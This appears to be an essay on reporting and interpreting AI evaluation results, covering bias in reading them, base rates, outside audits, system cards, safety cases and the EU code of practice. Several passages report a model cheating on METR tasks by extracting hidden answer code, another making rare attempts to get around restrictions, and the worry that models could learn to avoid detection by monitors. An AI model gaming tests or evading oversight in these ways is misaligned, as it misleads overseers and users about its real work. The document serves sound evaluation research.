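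An evaluation report could print a question beside its main result, asking readers whether they would have judged the evaluation the same way if it had produced the opposite result. This seems to be untested, but a similar question worked when Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, repeated the experiment in which people read studies about the death penalty. Telling participants to ask themselves this question about each study removed the bias, while telling others to be as objective and unbiased as possible did not help. The question gave people something specific to do, whereas the general advice to be sceptical in Peters and Scharlau's experiment made people do worse.

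### What to put beside a score

A person who doubts a test needs evidence about its validity that doesn't depend on the model's score. This evidence can matter as much as the score, because a failure should lower her confidence in the model much less if she thinks the test may be invalid. For a tax test, the evidence could be how experienced accountants scored on the same questions. For a test of conduct, it should include how often the model seemed to recognise the test and whether it then behaved differently.

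The problems that a test missed in the past are also informative. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that appeared when staff used a long-running model internally. The company's tests before deployment had missed them, so it paused access and built new tests. A developer could publish a list of such misses beside its next good result. The list should also include the problems that the tests caught, because nobody sees the harm that a test prevented, and readers might otherwise judge the tests too harshly.

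A score is easier to use when it is written as "30 wrong answers in 100, compared with 12 for bookkeepers working alone" than as "70 per cent accurate". Frequencies reduced unwarranted reliance in the hotel-review experiment, and people used a model's score better when they knew their own score. For rare failures, readers also need a number that fits their own use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports attempts to get around restrictions, together with rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. That rate sounds negligible to a person who asks ten questions a day, but a firm whose agents produce 50,000 completions a day could see almost five such attempts daily.

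A tester could show what users miss by giving the assistant's answers to other bookkeepers, without the answer key, and counting how many errors they catch. If they catch nine of 30, a reader learns that her own tally of errors is probably far too low. The tester could also list the errors that the most bookkeepers missed. The evidence for these suggestions is indirect, because Fetchenhauer and Dunning's experiment gave people feedback on their own decisions and corrected distrust, not excessive trust.

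Sampling a model's outputs at random keeps the developer from choosing flattering examples, but a small sample usually misses rare faults. If one output in ten is faulty, a sample of five has a 41 per cent chance of including a faulty one. If one in 100 is faulty, the chance is 5 per cent.

### Lapsed results and outside checks

Because users may not notice that a developer has replaced a model, a report should name the version tested and state what would make the result no longer valid. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), a good example, argues mainly from evidence about Claude Opus 4 and sets out the conditions under which the argument would apply to a later model. Anthropic found that Opus 4.1 met these conditions but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. Few users will look up this information, so a notice in the software when the model changes might work better.

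Outsiders found the missing miles in the Autosteer data and the weak performance of the Epic sepsis model. They can also show readers which evidence a conclusion depends on. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the work of its entry-level researchers. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the models, so the claim rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. Even if all 16 had agreed, and were a random sample, up to one in six of their colleagues could have disagreed.

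Outside checks vary in how independent they are. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and it told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. For its inquiry into the incidents at Anthropic, METR negotiated wider access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to staff allowed to share confidential information.

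Outside checks improve the evidence, but readers may give them as little weight as people gave the certificate in the robo-advisor experiment.

### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how readers can draw opposite conclusions from a careful report. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, where length means how long the task would take a person. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against confusing this with how long the model can keep running.

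The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
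| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks measure reliably |

Someone who thinks AI companies exaggerate can quote the 11.3-hour figure and point out that METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that this figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. Someone who expects AI to automate research soon can quote 270 hours and argue that a model clever enough to steal the answer is very capable. The confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours excludes 270 but doesn't settle the dispute, because it covers only the uncertainty that remains after choosing to count cheating as failure.

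The scoring rules also suit different questions. A firm that wants a task done as instructed should count cheating as failure, or as worse than failure, because the result may look like success. Someone who wants to know what the model could do without cheating learns little from an attempt in which it cheated.

METR guarded against selective quotation by giving the three figures together and stating that none was a robust measurement. Both eWEEK and Transformer kept that warning. METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR already believed in that trend before the test. This is a reasonable default, but readers should know that the conclusion depends on it.

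METR found the misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had detected and shared it. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. This is consistent, because if finding misbehaviour raises confidence in the monitoring, finding none should lower it. But unless someone says in advance what would show that a clean record is genuine, people could explain away any result. METR thinks checking whether a clean record is genuine would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

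Detection also helps only if someone acts on it. The day after METR published, OpenAI staff let the ExploitGym run continue despite the scanning alert.

A results paragraph that follows the measures might read:

> In June 2026 METR could not obtain a usable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate is 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if we exclude attempts that involved cheating, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. We ask readers not to quote any of these figures alone. The model cheated more than any other public model we have tested with this software, and a user who saw only its final answers could have mistaken some of them for honest work. We believe it is not far ahead of other models, based on the long-term trend and scores supplied by OpenAI rather than on this test. Our findings apply only to the version we tested, not to retrained versions. OpenAI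 reviewed this text and could have blocked conclusions based on confidential information.

The paragraph would be better if it included the number of runs in which the model cheated and a decision rule set before the test. METR did have a standard scoring rule, and was right not to follow it blindly. It could also have set a second rule that the test is inconclusive if reasonable scoring methods give figures that differ by more than a factor of three. Here the highest figure was about 24 times the lowest.

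### System cards, safety cases and EU model reports

Anthropic publishes a system card with each model and, less often, a risk report that covers all its models. In the Opus 5 card of 24 July 2026, it rated the risk of serious harm from misaligned models as "very low", though higher than it was before the Mythos Preview model. It gave this rating partly because Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which already had that rating, and behaved no worse. Reusing an earlier rating saves work, but any mistake in it carries over to the new model.

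Three weeks later Anthropic raised its general rating to "low", as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports. Anyone who read the Opus 5 card after that would have found an outdated rating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, gives the new rating and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

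The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic as saying that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating, and concludes that the change reflected uncertainty and not new evidence. But the incidents were evidence, and more uncertainty about a small risk usually raises the overall estimate of it. Suppose a developer is sure that the chance of a disaster is 1 in 10,000, then comes to think there is a 10 per cent chance that it is 1 in 100. Its overall estimate rises to about 11 in 10,000, although it still thinks the original figure is probably right. A report would show this better with a range of probabilities than with a change from "very low" to "low".

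The Opus 5 card also explains why Anthropic no longer relies on a set of research tasks it used to give its models. Anthropic took failure on the tasks as a sign that a model could not greatly speed up AI research, but Opus 5 beat the thresholds for top human performance on all but two of them. Anthropic now relies mainly on its staff's experience that the model is not close to replacing them. If failing such a test was reassuring, passing it should make people at least slightly more worried, even though it doesn't show that a model is dangerous. A report should state how much more worried they should be.

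In a test of political influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range associated with one of Anthropic's risk thresholds. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated people and seemed saturated, meaning it was so easy that it could not distinguish between the best models. The use of simulated people would be a reason to doubt a low score too, but saturation is a reason to doubt only high scores. Readers could better judge the "inconclusive" label if Anthropic had said before the test which scores it would treat that way.

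A safety case is an argument as well as a collection of results. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and note that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for developers of the most capable models, and OpenAI made its own proposal in September 2026. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. A safety case would also require OpenAI to explain why the evidence was enough.

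This format exposes auxiliary hypotheses, because the developer has to state, for example, that its tests resemble real use. But someone who sets out to argue that a system is safe may look mainly for reasons to think so. A second team could write the strongest case against release, much as Lord, Lepper and Preston had people consider the opposite result. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, publishing their argument with an internal review and an independent one from METR.

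The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI covers more of the seven measures than Anthropic's cards do. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers of the most advanced models to explain in a model report why they consider the risks acceptable, and to list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. They must also describe how they scored each evaluation, include at least five random samples from it, and attach outside evaluators' reports or explain why there were none. They must update the report after serious incidents or major changes to the model, and usually every six months for their most capable models.

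The code's main weakness is that developers have to give the full report only to the EU's AI Office. They need to publish only a summary, and only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The code also allows confidentiality agreements to limit which outside reports a developer attaches, so an arrangement like the one between METR and OpenAI could still keep some findings out of the full report.

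### What different readers need

The bookkeeper needs a few lines about her own kind of work rather than five random transcripts of a model attacking a simulated network. She might read that version 3 got 30 of 100 sales tax questions wrong, that bookkeepers working alone got 12 wrong, and that other bookkeepers caught only nine of the model's 30 errors. She also needs to know which answers to check.

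Operators need to know how a system performs where they use it. A hospital that buys a sepsis model has to choose an alert threshold, so it needs the number of missed cases and false alarms at each threshold. It also needs a way to repeat the test on its own patients. The supplier should tell the hospital when an update makes the old results invalid.

Regulators have to check the argument itself, so they need the raw outputs, the abandoned tests and the right to request more. The code lets the AI Office ask for further random samples. Regulators also see reports from several developers, so they could record how often each company's tests missed problems that later came to light, which no single user or operator could do.

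### Objections

In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that a developer can drop a threshold after a model crosses it, or just before. Anthropic had a threshold for models that could significantly help people develop new biological or chemical weapons. It narrowed this to models that could replace the scarce experts such work requires, a threshold that is harder to reach. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic calls the change a revision in its policy but a clarification in the system card.

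Some changes to thresholds are justified, because an early threshold may turn out to measure the wrong thing. Stating thresholds in advance lets outsiders notice a bad change, though it can't prevent one. The EU code helps by requiring a log of how and why a developer updated its report. Developers could also score new models against the old threshold, so that readers can see whether the change affected the outcome.

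A longer report also gives people more results to quote selectively. If it contains 20 independent results, each with a 5 per cent chance of looking alarming by luck, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. Motivated critics can then quote that result, while motivated supporters quote the best of the others. The developer can reduce this problem by deciding before testing which result will be the main one and putting the rest in an appendix. Withholding the details would be worse, as the Autosteer figure showed.

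Detailed disclosure can also increase trust. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz calls some of the August report's revelations alarming but says that it improved his view overall, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to disclose them all. That reasoning is sound if he did expect such mistakes beforehand. But people can easily believe afterwards that they expected what they read, which is another reason to write predictions down.

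Finally, a report can do harm by lowering trust in everything a system does. Suppose the assistant's 70 right answers consist of 48 out of 50 on tax rates and 22 out of 50 on exemptions, while the bookkeeper gets 40 out of 50 right on each. If a general warning makes her stop using the assistant, she gets 80 right by herself. If she sees the two scores separately, she can use the assistant for rates and do exemptions herself, and get 88 right. A report that lists only failures would not show her that the assistant is better than she is at tax rates.
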